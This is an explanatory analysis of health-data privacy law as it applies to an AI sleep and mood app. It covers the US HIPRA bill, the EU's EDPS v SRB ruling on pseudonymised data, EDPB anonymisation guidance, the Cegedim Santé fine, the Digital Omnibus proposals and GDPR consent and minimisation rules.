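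The bill would cover information that could identify a person and relates to their health, care or payment for care, even if no clinic or insurer had held it. Marta's mood entries and depression score would clearly be covered. Her step counts probably would be too, at least when the company uses them to estimate her mental health. A company that decides why and how to process such information would be a "regulated entity", and a vendor that processes it on the company's behalf would be a "service provider".

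Before approving the bill in July 2026, the committee replaced its entire text. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) compares the new version with the original, U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025). The changes that matter most here are:

| Subject | Introduced in November 2025 | Approved in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | A national standard at least equivalent to HIPAA's | At least Expert Determination; Safe Harbor alone is not enough |
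| Re-identification | Recipients must promise in writing not to attempt it | An express ban, with civil penalties |
| Data for AI | HHS guidance on the minimum necessary | Binding HHS rules, with a review at least every three years |
| Wellness data | Companies must tell users that HIPAA does not protect it and let them opt out | No such duty |

The new de-identification standard would affect the example app's consumer version most. The company could no longer rely on deleting the 18 identifiers and would instead need an expert's finding, and probably further ones as the monthly training files accumulated.

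The AI rules would apply HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard to models. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026) quotes the new text as covering information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. Because the text includes "operate", HHS would have to consider what a finished model receives each time someone uses it. HHS might ask whether training the risk model requires bedtimes to the minute or only to the nearest half hour, and whether the chatbot needs a week of journal entries to explain why Marta is tired. The bill does not specify what is necessary in either case.

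Liu writes in his article for the Petrie-Flom Center that the bill would leave hospitals' duties under HIPAA unchanged. The text Budhraja quotes is slightly broader, because the AI rules would also cover protected health information. A clinic and its developer could therefore face new limits on the data they give a model, even if their main privacy rules stayed the same.

The new version would also

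- require written authorisation, which the user could revoke, before a company sold, licensed or transferred health information or used it for marketing;
- stop companies from collecting or keeping more than they reasonably need, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention and research under a review board;
- give people the right to have their information deleted within 30 days; and
- forbid companies to hand it to a government body without a warrant, subpoena or similar legal demand.

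The committee removed a simpler duty from the original bill. Before a device or app began generating wellness data, which the bill defined to include "step counts", the company would have had to give each user a plain-language notice that HIPAA did not protect the data. It would also have had to let users opt out. Budhraja, writing for a company that sells health-data software, calls the deletion the most consequential change for consumer health products, because this duty would have applied without further rules from HHS.

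There was a reasonable case for dropping the notice. Once HHS had written comparable protections for apps, telling users that HIPAA did not apply could have misled them into thinking their data had no protection at all, and many would have tapped past the notice. But the notice would have become mandatory a year after enactment, while HHS would have 18 months to write the main privacy rules. In the meantime, users would at least have learned that HIPAA did not apply, which many of them do not know.

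The bill would not let individuals sue. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so Marta could still bring a claim in Washington if she lived there. A company with users across the country would have to follow both the federal law and the stronger state laws.

### Status and competing bills

S. 3097 is not law. The committee formally reported it to the Senate on August 4, 2026, which made it eligible for a vote, and the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* lists no later action. If the bill does not pass both houses before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare* (Greig, 2026) reports that a different Cassidy bill, on health care cybersecurity, passed the Senate in the autumn.

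A general privacy bill from House Republicans would replace the separate state consumer privacy laws with a single federal one, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). Representative John Joyce introduced the bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on April 22, 2026. It could end Washington State's consent rules and private suits, which S. 3097 would preserve. Consent was among the disputed points at a House hearing on the bill on June 3, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kerry (2026) argues in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round* that the draft makes it harder to reach the bipartisan agreement it would need.

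In June 2026, lawmakers also proposed a narrower ban on companies selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The ban would protect what Marta types to the chatbot. She doesn't enter the depression score that the company works out from her bedtimes, so protection for that score would depend on how the final text treated inferences.

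## When is pseudonymised data still personal data in the EU?

Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR has no list of identifiers that a company can delete to take data outside the law. It covers data for as long as someone can identify the person behind it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The company behind the example app can always identify its 20,000 EU users because it holds the lookup table. The data's status is less clear for an organisation that receives the rows without the table. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that the same data can be personal for one recipient but not for another. The European Commission has proposed adding its own version of that rule to the GDPR, but the member states' governments have rejected the proposed wording.

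### The test in the GDPR

Article 4(1) of the GDPR, which defines personal data, treats a person as identifiable if they can be identified directly or indirectly, for example through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier or features of their physical, mental or social identity.

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information. The company must keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures. Replacing a user's email address with a code does not meet this definition if every engineer can open the lookup table.

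The test for whether someone is identifiable comes from Recital 26. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles. Anyone assessing identifiability must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, either by the controller "or by another person", taking into account objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

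Lawyers have long disagreed about the words "or by another person". On the absolute reading, data is personal for everyone as long as anyone can identify the person. If the app company gave Marta's coded rows to a university in Lisbon, they would be personal data there too, because the company has the lookup table. On the relative reading, the rows would be personal data for the university only if it could identify her with whatever help it could reasonably get.

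Earlier judgments offered support to both sides. In *Breyer* (2016), German federal websites stored visitors' IP addresses, but only the internet providers knew the visitors' names. The Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data for the websites' operator if it had legal means of obtaining the names, which German law seemed to offer after a cyberattack. The Court therefore counted information held by someone else, but only because the operator could obtain it. In *OC v Commission* (2024), which concerned an EU press release about an unnamed scientist, the Court considered what investigative journalists could find out, since press releases are meant for journalists.

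### The comments sent to Deloitte

The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, under a regulation that defines personal data as the GDPR does.

In June 2017 the SRB adopted a resolution scheme for the failing Spanish bank Banco Popular Español, under which another bank, Santander, bought it and kept it running. Banco Popular's shareholders and some of its creditors lost their investments. The SRB had the consultancy Deloitte estimate whether they would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. It then published a preliminary decision on compensation and asked the affected shareholders and creditors for their views. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between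 nuance and caution*, describes two phases, in which people registered through an online form and later submitted comments.

The SRB gave each comment an alphanumeric code and sent 1,104 of them to Deloitte without names. Only the SRB could match the codes to the registration forms. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and some of the people affected complained. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told them about Deloitte. In April 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors.

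On appeal, the EDPS (2025) argued for something close to the absolute reading. Nobody disputed that the SRB could identify who wrote the comments, so the EDPS considered them personal data even if Deloitte provably had no access to the SRB's table.

The Court of Justice ruled on three points on September 4, 2025:

- The comments related to their authors. The General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine each comment's content, purpose and effect, but the Court held that an opinion is by nature closely linked to the person who holds it.
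- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for every person in every case. It may be personal for the sender but not for the recipient.
- The SRB should have told people about Deloitte anyway. The duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects the data, and at that time the comments were personal data for the SRB.

On the second point, the Court rejected the EDPS's argument but set a demanding test. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the comments would stop being personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation and the SRB's measures really prevented it from attributing comments to people by other means, such as cross-checking them against other information. The Court did not have to decide whether Deloitte met those conditions, because the SRB lost on the third point either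 way.

The third point rests on the purpose of the notice, which is to tell people who will receive their data so that they can decide whether to provide it. They cannot make that decision if the duty to inform them depends on what a recipient is later able to do. As eucrim explains, the Court set aside the General Court's judgment, rejected the SRB's argument on this duty and sent the rest of the case back.

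So the example app's sign-up notice should tell Marta about the Lisbon university, even if her rows are anonymous once they arrive there. The company cannot leave out a recipient just because it sends only codes.

*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) treats the judgment as a win for the relative reading, and on identifiability it was. But the judgment also contains a limit that recipients could easily overlook. If the university is reasonably likely to pass the rows to someone else, and nobody can rule out that the new recipient could identify Marta, the EDPB reads the judgment as making the data personal for the transfer, for the new recipient and, indirectly, for the university. A university that plans to publish its research files must therefore consider what every reader might know, including the company that made Marta's watch.

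### How to pseudonymise

The EDPB adopted *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* in January 2025 as a draft for consultation. They treat pseudonymisation mainly as a safeguard, which can reduce the harm from a leak and help a company meet its other duties under the GDPR. Applied to the app, the main steps are:

1. Decide what the pseudonymisation is for, and which people must be unable to tell who the data is about. The draft calls the setting in which those people work the "pseudonymisation domain". For the risk model, it might be the engineers who train it.
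2. Replace names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, either with random codes from a lookup table or with codes from a cryptographic function that uses a secret key.
3. Examine what remains. A birth date, a rare illness or a journal entry about Daniel can identify Marta without the table, so the company may need to remove it or make it less precise.
4. Keep the table or key away from those people, restrict access to it, and prevent the data from leaving the domain without a fresh assessment.

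A company can also give the same person a different code for each recipient. If Marta is 7QK2 in the university's file and M83D in a sleep clinic's, the university and the clinic cannot combine their files just by matching codes. They could still try to link the files by matching her bedtimes, which is why the third step matters so much for behavioural data.

The EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines predate *EDPS v SRB* and partly conflict with it. The draft treats pseudonymised data as personal even when different parties hold the data and the lookup table, whereas the Court held that this depends on whether the party holding the data can reasonably identify the people in it. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported in early 2026 that the EDPB was still finalising the guidelines. The steps in the draft remain sound engineering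 advice, but a company should not rely on it to decide whether the GDPR applies to a recipient.

### When data counts as anonymous

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 on anonymisation do take account of the judgment. They begin with whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous. The first question is usually easy for a sleep app, because a bedtime describes what somebody did. Information about a thing can also relate to a person if someone uses it to judge her or if its use could affect her. A mattress sensor's readings would relate to Marta if the app used them to score her sleep.

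The draft defines identification broadly, as distinguishing a person from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them there, even if nobody learns their name.

A stable code can therefore be enough to make data personal, as it is when an advertising firm recognises the same phone on several websites and picks adverts for it. One way to reconcile this with *EDPS v SRB*, where Deloitte also received codes, is that Deloitte only analysed the comments and could not use the codes to reach the people who wrote them, while an advertising firm encounters the same user repeatedly. The Lisbon university would be in much the same position as Deloitte if it only studied old records.

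#### Who might identify Marta, and how

If the university could easily hire a specialist to match the rows to names, the EDPB counts that as one of the university's own means, even if the university lacks the skills itself. The company may also have to consider rogue employees, users' partners and neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. Daniel, who knows when Marta goes to bed, matters to the assessment only if he could get the file or help someone who has it.

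The EDPB warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. A researcher who uses the same fitness app as Marta might recognise her step counts without looking for her.

#### Legal bans and contracts

The Court of Justice has held that a method of identification might not count if the law prohibits it. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point because people generally obey the law. The presumption no longer applies if there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use the method anyway, for example because nobody enforces the ban or because others have broken it in similar situations.

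In one of the draft's examples, a media company gives a public authority data that identifies people only when combined with records on the company's servers. The law forbids the authority to break into those servers, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But hackers beyond the reach of EU law have broken into the company's systems before, and its security is out of date. If they intercepted the data, they could probably get the records too, so it would be personal data for them. The company decides to improve its security before testing again whether the data is anonymous.

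The EDPB does not treat a contractual promise not to identify anyone as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. Such a promise can support technical measures if the company can verify and enforce it. In the US, by contrast, the FTC's test and Washington State's law both require contractual promises as part of de-identification. A US company that sends coded data to a European partner and relies mostly on such a promise has probably not made the data anonymous under the GDPR.

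#### Two ways to do the assessment

The EDPB offers companies a contextual approach and a simplified one. The contextual approach applies the full legal test by examining what each relevant organisation could reasonably do. It takes a lot of work, and a company that overlooks something about a recipient may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous.

Under the simplified approach, the company ignores those differences and asks whether identification is possible given any information or resources that anyone might have. This leads to the opposite error of treating data as personal when it is anonymous for its recipients. The simplified approach is optional and does not change the legal standard, so a complainant cannot use it to prove that data is personal. A company can start with it and turn to the contextual approach only if it finds that identification is possible.

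#### Isolation, linkage and inference

With either approach, the company tests the data against three criteria. If the data meets all three, the company can safely treat it as anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further.

Suppose the app company prepares a file for the Lisbon university. The file gives each of the 20,000 users a new random code and lists their sex, year of birth, and 30 nights of bedtimes and daily steps, but leaves out their journals.

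**No Record Isolation** requires that no combination of values be unique to one person. A file with 30 bedtimes and 30 step counts per user fails, because almost no two users will share all 60 values. More columns and finer detail make unique records more likely, so this criterion is very hard for behavioural data to meet.

**No Linkage** concerns whether someone could connect a record to information about the same person in another dataset. Data is more likely to pass if nobody has recorded it elsewhere, as with answers to an opinion survey with no demographic details. Step counts from a watch are less likely to pass because the watch's maker may also have them. Rounding the counts may not help much, because some matching techniques work well on inaccurate data, according to the EDPB.

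**No Inference** requires that nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person, relies on the data and does not simply follow from general knowledge or patterns in the wider population. To test whether a conclusion relies on Marta's data, the company can produce the file twice, once with her record and once without it. If the file shows that people who go to bed after one tend to report lower moods, a reader could guess that Marta's mood is low. The reader would make the same guess without her record, so the guess does not breach the criterion. But if the file reveals that Marta slept for four hours on March 10, that conclusion depends on her record.

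Averages and totals can also reveal information about one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report shows that five of the six earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An app that published the average mood of a clinic's patients every week could create the same problem if only one patient joined that week.

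The university file fails at least the first two criteria of the simplified approach, so the company would turn to the contextual approach. It would have to ask whether the university can get named step counts or might hire someone who can, how well the university protects the file, and whether the university will pass it on. In a comparable example, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses with patients' sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute assumes that the table might leak, but finds it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach people who know that a particular patient is in it. On those facts, nobody who might get the table could link a diagnosis to a patient.

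The Lisbon file might pass in the same way, but the margin looks smaller because the file contains far more detail about each person and the watch company's records would confirm who is in it. One identifiable person is also enough to make the GDPR apply to the whole file, unless the company separates the personal records from the rest. The company has to show that the risk is insignificant for all 20,000 users, including the night nurse with the very unusual bedtimes.

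Data that counts as anonymous now may not remain so, because re-identification techniques improve and new datasets become available. The EDPB therefore recommends building in a safety margin and rechecking the data periodically. Companies that assessed their data under the previous EU guidance, from 2014, do not have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB considers periodic checks good practice for them too. Anonymising personal data is itself a use of personal data, so the company needs a legal ground for it.

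#### What AI changes

In the draft, the EDPB expects AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people, particularly when the clues are scattered across public sources. For example, someone who once needed a week to connect a journal entry about a bus crash with local news reports and social media posts may now need only a few minutes. Since cost and time are part of the legal test, data that was anonymous when a company released it can later become personal even if the data itself hasn't changed.

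The draft also covers AI models and synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real records. Someone who asks the right questions can learn about a particular person from either. If prompting a model produced a specific and meaningful conclusion about Marta, the model would fail the No Inference criterion. A separate EDPB opinion addresses whether that brings the model itself under the GDPR.

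### The hosted language model

A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, cannot treat the data as non-personal just because it is unable to identify anyone. If the controller can identify the people, the data are personal for both. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. Without this rule, companies could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work and keeping the names themselves.

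This means that while the language-model vendor only answers users' questions for the app company, Marta's question and her week of journal entries are personal data for the vendor, even if the app leaves out her name and code. The vendor needs a processing contract and must follow the company's instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the company.

The position changes if the vendor also uses the entries to improve its own models. The vendor then decides the purpose and is no longer a processor for that use, so whether the data is personal depends on whether the vendor can reasonably identify the people in it. The vendor could rely on *EDPS v SRB* and argue that it never had the lookup table.

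That argument is weak for a journal, though it would be quite strong for a message that contains only "I slept five hours, why am I tired?" Marta's entries mention Daniel and the dates on which he took the children, and other users may type their full names or employers. The vendor can search the web, and may have an account in Marta's name if she uses its public chatbot. Even if most entries identified nobody, the vendor would have to treat the whole collection as personal data unless it could reliably separate out the entries that identified someone. A vendor that wants to train on users' journals should therefore assume that the GDPR applies.

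Even if the pseudonymised entries are not personal data for the vendor, they are personal data for the app company when it sends them. The company therefore still has to tell users about the vendor and have a legal ground for sending the entries.

| Who holds Marta's data | What it has | Is it personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Her rows and the lookup table | Yes |
| Language-model vendor, answering for the app | Her question and journal entries | Yes, because the app company can identify her |
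| The same vendor, training its own models | The same entries | Very probably, because of what people write in journals |
| Analytics supplier, grouping users for adverts | Her taps and an identifier for her phone | Yes, because it can single her out and treat her differently |
| Lisbon university, doing its own research | A new code, bedtimes and steps | Possibly not, if it cannot match them to names and will not pass them on |

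### The fine on Cegedim Santé

The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined the health software company Cegedim Santé €800,000 on September 5, 2024, in a case that depended on whether patient data without names was still personal data. Cegedim Santé sells software that doctors use to manage appointments, patient records and prescriptions. The company invited some of these doctors to join a panel that supplied data from their patients' files, and its clients used the data for studies and statistics. The files had no names, but they included details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

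The company regarded the data as anonymous and had not obtained the authorisation that French law requires for such a database. The CNIL concluded that the data was only pseudonymised. Each patient of a given doctor had a unique identifier that linked new information to that patient's earlier records, and the CNIL found that someone could identify patients from the linked records by reasonable means. The fine also covered a separate fault in how the company collected patients' reimbursement histories.

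The CNIL decided the case a year before *EDPS v SRB*. Cegedim could now argue more forcefully that a unique code and a distinctive record do not prove that anyone can name the person concerned. That argument is correct but limited, and the EDPB's draft supports it because failing the No Record Isolation criterion leads only to further analysis.

The CNIL's conclusion about Cegedim probably still stands, because it was based on the company holding years of detailed medical history and supplying the software the data came from, rather than on a third party holding a key. A diagnosis, a hospital stay and a date of sick leave may be enough for an employer or a journalist to recognise someone. The position of Cegedim's clients is less certain, because *EDPS v SRB* requires a separate assessment of what each client could do with the part of the data it received.

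The example app creates the same kind of record. If the company stores a user's bedtimes under the same code for three years, the code links more than a thousand nights. Changing the code every month would make the histories shorter and harder to recognise, but the company could then no longer train the risk model on how a person's sleep changes over a year.

### The proposal to change the definition

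On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data in Article 4(1):

- Information is not personal for every organisation merely because another organisation can identify the person.
- It is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
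- It does not become personal for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission adopt rules on when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

The law firm Foley's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation impact on the GDPR's Definition* describes the three sentences as reinforcing principles already in the recitals and case law. That is a fair description of the first two. The third is harder to reconcile with *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court held that the prospect of a transfer to someone who can identify people may make data personal. A court might reconcile the two by distinguishing a merely potential recipient from a likely one, but companies would certainly test the limits of the new sentence.

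Suppose a data broker buys the app's coded rows, cannot identify anyone from them, and resells them to a watch manufacturer that can. Under the present case law, the rows are personal data for the broker if the resale is reasonably likely, but under the Commission's wording the broker could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They thought it went further than the Court had, and they opposed letting the Commission decide what is no longer personal data, because that decision would determine the GDPR's scope. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *Data Omnibus Analysis* (2026) that data usually passes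 through long chains of organisations, which could reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

Companies had hoped to keep the new definition. When the member states moved to drop it, Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), a group from 11 EU states, wrote to the EU institutions, "This is not a good idea." *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, argues that non-binding guidance has at times led national authorities to different interpretations and that the law itself should settle the threshold. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the member states' version leaves the decision with the same authorities whose broad interpretations had made the GDPR a "law of everything".

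EDRi's objection to conflicting answers partly applies to the Court's judgment itself, under which the same rows can already be personal for the app company and anonymous for a university. The businesses are right that this leaves recipients unsure, and that companies have less reason to pseudonymise carefully if doing so never changes their obligations. But a university that wrongly treats anonymous data as personal only does some unnecessary paperwork. If a broker wrongly decides it cannot identify anyone, it will not answer Marta's requests, report a leak to the authorities or limit how long it keeps her records, and she may never learn that it has them. This difference in harm is a good reason to codify the judgment with its limit on onward transfers, and to leave out the Commission's third sentence.

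The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, deleted the new definition in a draft of February 20, 2026. In an explanatory note of April 17, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's presidency said that the definition and Article 41a were deleted because most delegations wanted this. It proposed a new Article 29a instead, which would move parts of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents people other than the controller from identifying someone. The opinion would not bind companies or national authorities directly, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

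The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament agrees its own position.

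The Parliament is divided. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading its work on the package, has said that the package should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members for its *Ranking* of October 12 and found that the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, had proposed many that would weaken privacy, including some that would narrow the scope of the protections.

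Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current Article 4(1) applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*. Even under the Commission's original wording, the example app's own records would still have been personal data for the company, because it can look up who 7QK2 is at any time.

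## What does the GDPR demand when AI processes health data?

The company behind the example app must follow the GDPR for the records of all its 20,000 EU users. The rules are stricter for special category data, which includes data concerning health. Article 9 forbids companies to process such data unless an exception applies. Mood scores clearly count as health data, but bedtimes and step counts are harder to classify.

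### When behavioural data becomes health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data that relates to someone's physical or mental health and reveals information about their health status. Recital 35 extends this to past and future health and lists "disease risk" as an example, whatever the source of the information. Marta's depression score of 0.71 is an estimate of her disease risk.

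A bedtime reveals something about health only if someone draws a conclusion from it. The Court of Justice has held that data can count as special category data even when the sensitive information has to be deduced. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some people to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing the names counted as processing special category data because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name.

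In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued him for processing customers' health data without their consent. The Court held that the orders were health data even if a customer might have been buying for someone else, because the medicine was probably for the customer.

Marta's score of 0.71 is health data even if she is not depressed. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company intended to obtain it.

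A single count of 212 steps between eight and nine in the morning reveals almost nothing. In 2015, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, considered the steps from one walk not to be health data if an app cannot combine them with other data and there is no medical context. It considered raw sensor data to be health data once someone can use it to draw a conclusion about a person's health or health risk. The example app draws such a conclusion every night from 30 days of bedtimes and morning steps, so those records are very probably health data. The same bedtimes might not be health data in an alarm clock app.

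The company also stores all of Marta's data in one row. The Court held in *Meta Platforms* that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set. The simplest course is to treat the whole row as health data.

Some lawyers think this reading is too broad. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court in *Lindenapotheke*, argued that an order for non-prescription medicine supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about who is ill. If such weak inferences are enough, supermarket receipts and late-night logins could also be health data. Companies would then have to ask for explicit consent so often that people would stop reading the requests.

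Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, a picture of a face counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify the person. Under a similar rule, the status of step counts would depend on what the company does with them. A leaked early draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited the GDPR's strict rules to data that directly reveals something sensitive, but the Commission left that change out of its published proposal.

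The objection is persuasive for a pedometer that only shows a daily total. It is much less persuasive for the example app, because the company itself draws the conclusion about users' health.

### Two legal grounds for every use

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a contract with the user or the company's legitimate interests. Health data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21, 2023) that data used under the health care exception still needs a ground under Article 6.

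Companies often rely on contracts and legitimate interests, but neither has an equivalent in Article 9. The contract with Marta may justify showing her a sleep chart under Article 6, for example, but the company still needs an exception for the health data in it. Three exceptions could matter here:

| Exception in Article 9 | Calculating Marta's score | Training the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, if she agrees to this use | Yes, if the company asks separately |
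| Health care | Only if the score serves care under a professional bound by secrecy | Difficult for a commercial product |
| Scientific research | A poor fit, since the score serves a user and not a study | Possible for a genuine study, if EU or national law allows it |

Explicit consent is the most realistic choice for a consumer app. Marta might give it by ticking a box beside "Use my sleep and steps to estimate my risk of depression". A pre-ticked box would not count. The company must be able to prove that she agreed, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. It should use a second box to ask whether it may train its AI on her data. If it refused to show her a sleep chart unless she agreed to training, her consent would probably not be freely given.

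The health care exception covers diagnosis and treatment, but someone with a duty of professional secrecy must be responsible for the processing. A clinic in Lyon that uses the app to monitor its patients could rely on the exception, but the app's provider could not rely on it for the consumer version, which involves no clinician.

The research exception is more promising for training. Recital 159 gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work and technological development. But the exception applies only where an EU or national law with suitable safeguards provides for it, so what it allows can differ between countries. German federal law, for example, allows researchers to use health data without consent if the use is necessary for the research and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A university study of sleep and relapse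 could meet that test, but retraining a product every month to reduce false alarms looks much more like ordinary product development.

The Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of the regulators' joint opinion, broadly supported a common definition. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states had dropped the change from an early compromise text.

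### What the Digital Omnibus would change for AI training

According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's Omnibus proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI. They can already do so in some cases. A company has to identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. The EDPB accepted legitimate interests as a ground for AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, so it and the EDPS consider a special provision unnecessary.

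The Council kept the idea in its October negotiating position and renumbered the provision Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The Council's text also specifies that safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whichever legal ground the company uses.

By contrast, the campaign group noyb thinks the wording would make companies' interests prevail almost automatically, even for data people entered decades ago. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the same duties would apply without them. That criticism of the safeguards seems right. It is less certain whether the balancing test would still protect anyone, and courts would probably have to decide.

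The Council's text contains a much narrower exception for health data. KIberblick reports that training material could contain such data only as an incidental remnant that the company did not set out to collect. A company that found health data would have to delete it or, if deletion was not technically possible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the idea of an exception for incidental data but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a system's life.

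This exception might help a developer whose web-scraped training data includes a few forum posts about illness, but it would not help the example app, which collects moods and bedtimes on purpose. Even if the Council's text became law unchanged, the company would still need explicit consent or another existing exception to train its risk model. But it would have a stronger incentive to argue that step counts are not health data, because Article 88bis could then be enough to permit the training.

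Under the ePrivacy Directive, an app generally needs consent to store or read information on a phone. KIberblick lists a proposed exemption for anonymous, aggregated audience measurement by the provider or a contractor working for it. The supplier of the analytics kit in the example would not qualify, because it combines users' taps into profiles for its own purposes.

None of this is law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that one parliamentary adviser expects it to take longer. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Digital Omnibus* on December 7, 2026, that divisions within the European People's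 Party had paused the Parliament's talks.

### The principles applied to the app

Even if Marta consents, the company must follow the principles in Article 5, which apply to every use of her data, whatever the legal ground.

#### Purpose limitation

A company must collect data for specified purposes and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Suppose the company keeps Marta's chats to investigate complaints, and an engineer later wants to train a new chatbot on them. The company would have to consider how closely the two purposes are connected, what users expected, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect users. Training on intimate chats about sleeplessness would probably be incompatible with the original purpose. If Marta consented only to the original use, the company should ask for her consent to the new one.

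Reusing data to fix a fault is easier to justify. In *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), a Hungarian internet provider copied customers' data into a test database after a server failure. The Court of Justice held that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose, since the provider needed a working system to serve those customers. The app company could probably examine a few of Marta's chats to see why her replies kept cutting off, but fixing that fault would not justify keeping the chats to train another product.

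#### Minimisation

The company may use only the data it needs for the purpose. When Marta asks why she is always tired, the app sends the language model a week of journal entries. It could instead calculate on its own server that she slept about five hours a night and usually went to bed at 01:40, and send those two facts with her question. If the reply is equally useful, the company didn't need to send the journal. Leaving the journal out also protects Daniel, whose personal data is in it even though he never signed up for the app.

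The company can test how much of each user's history it needs for training. It could train one version of the risk model on 30 nights per user and another on two years of data. If the second is no more accurate, the company has little reason to use the longer histories.

#### Storage limits

The GDPR sets no fixed period for most data, but a company may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Digi forgot about its test database for roughly 18 months, until an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people. The Court held that keeping the database after the tests had ended breached this principle, even though creating it might have been lawful.

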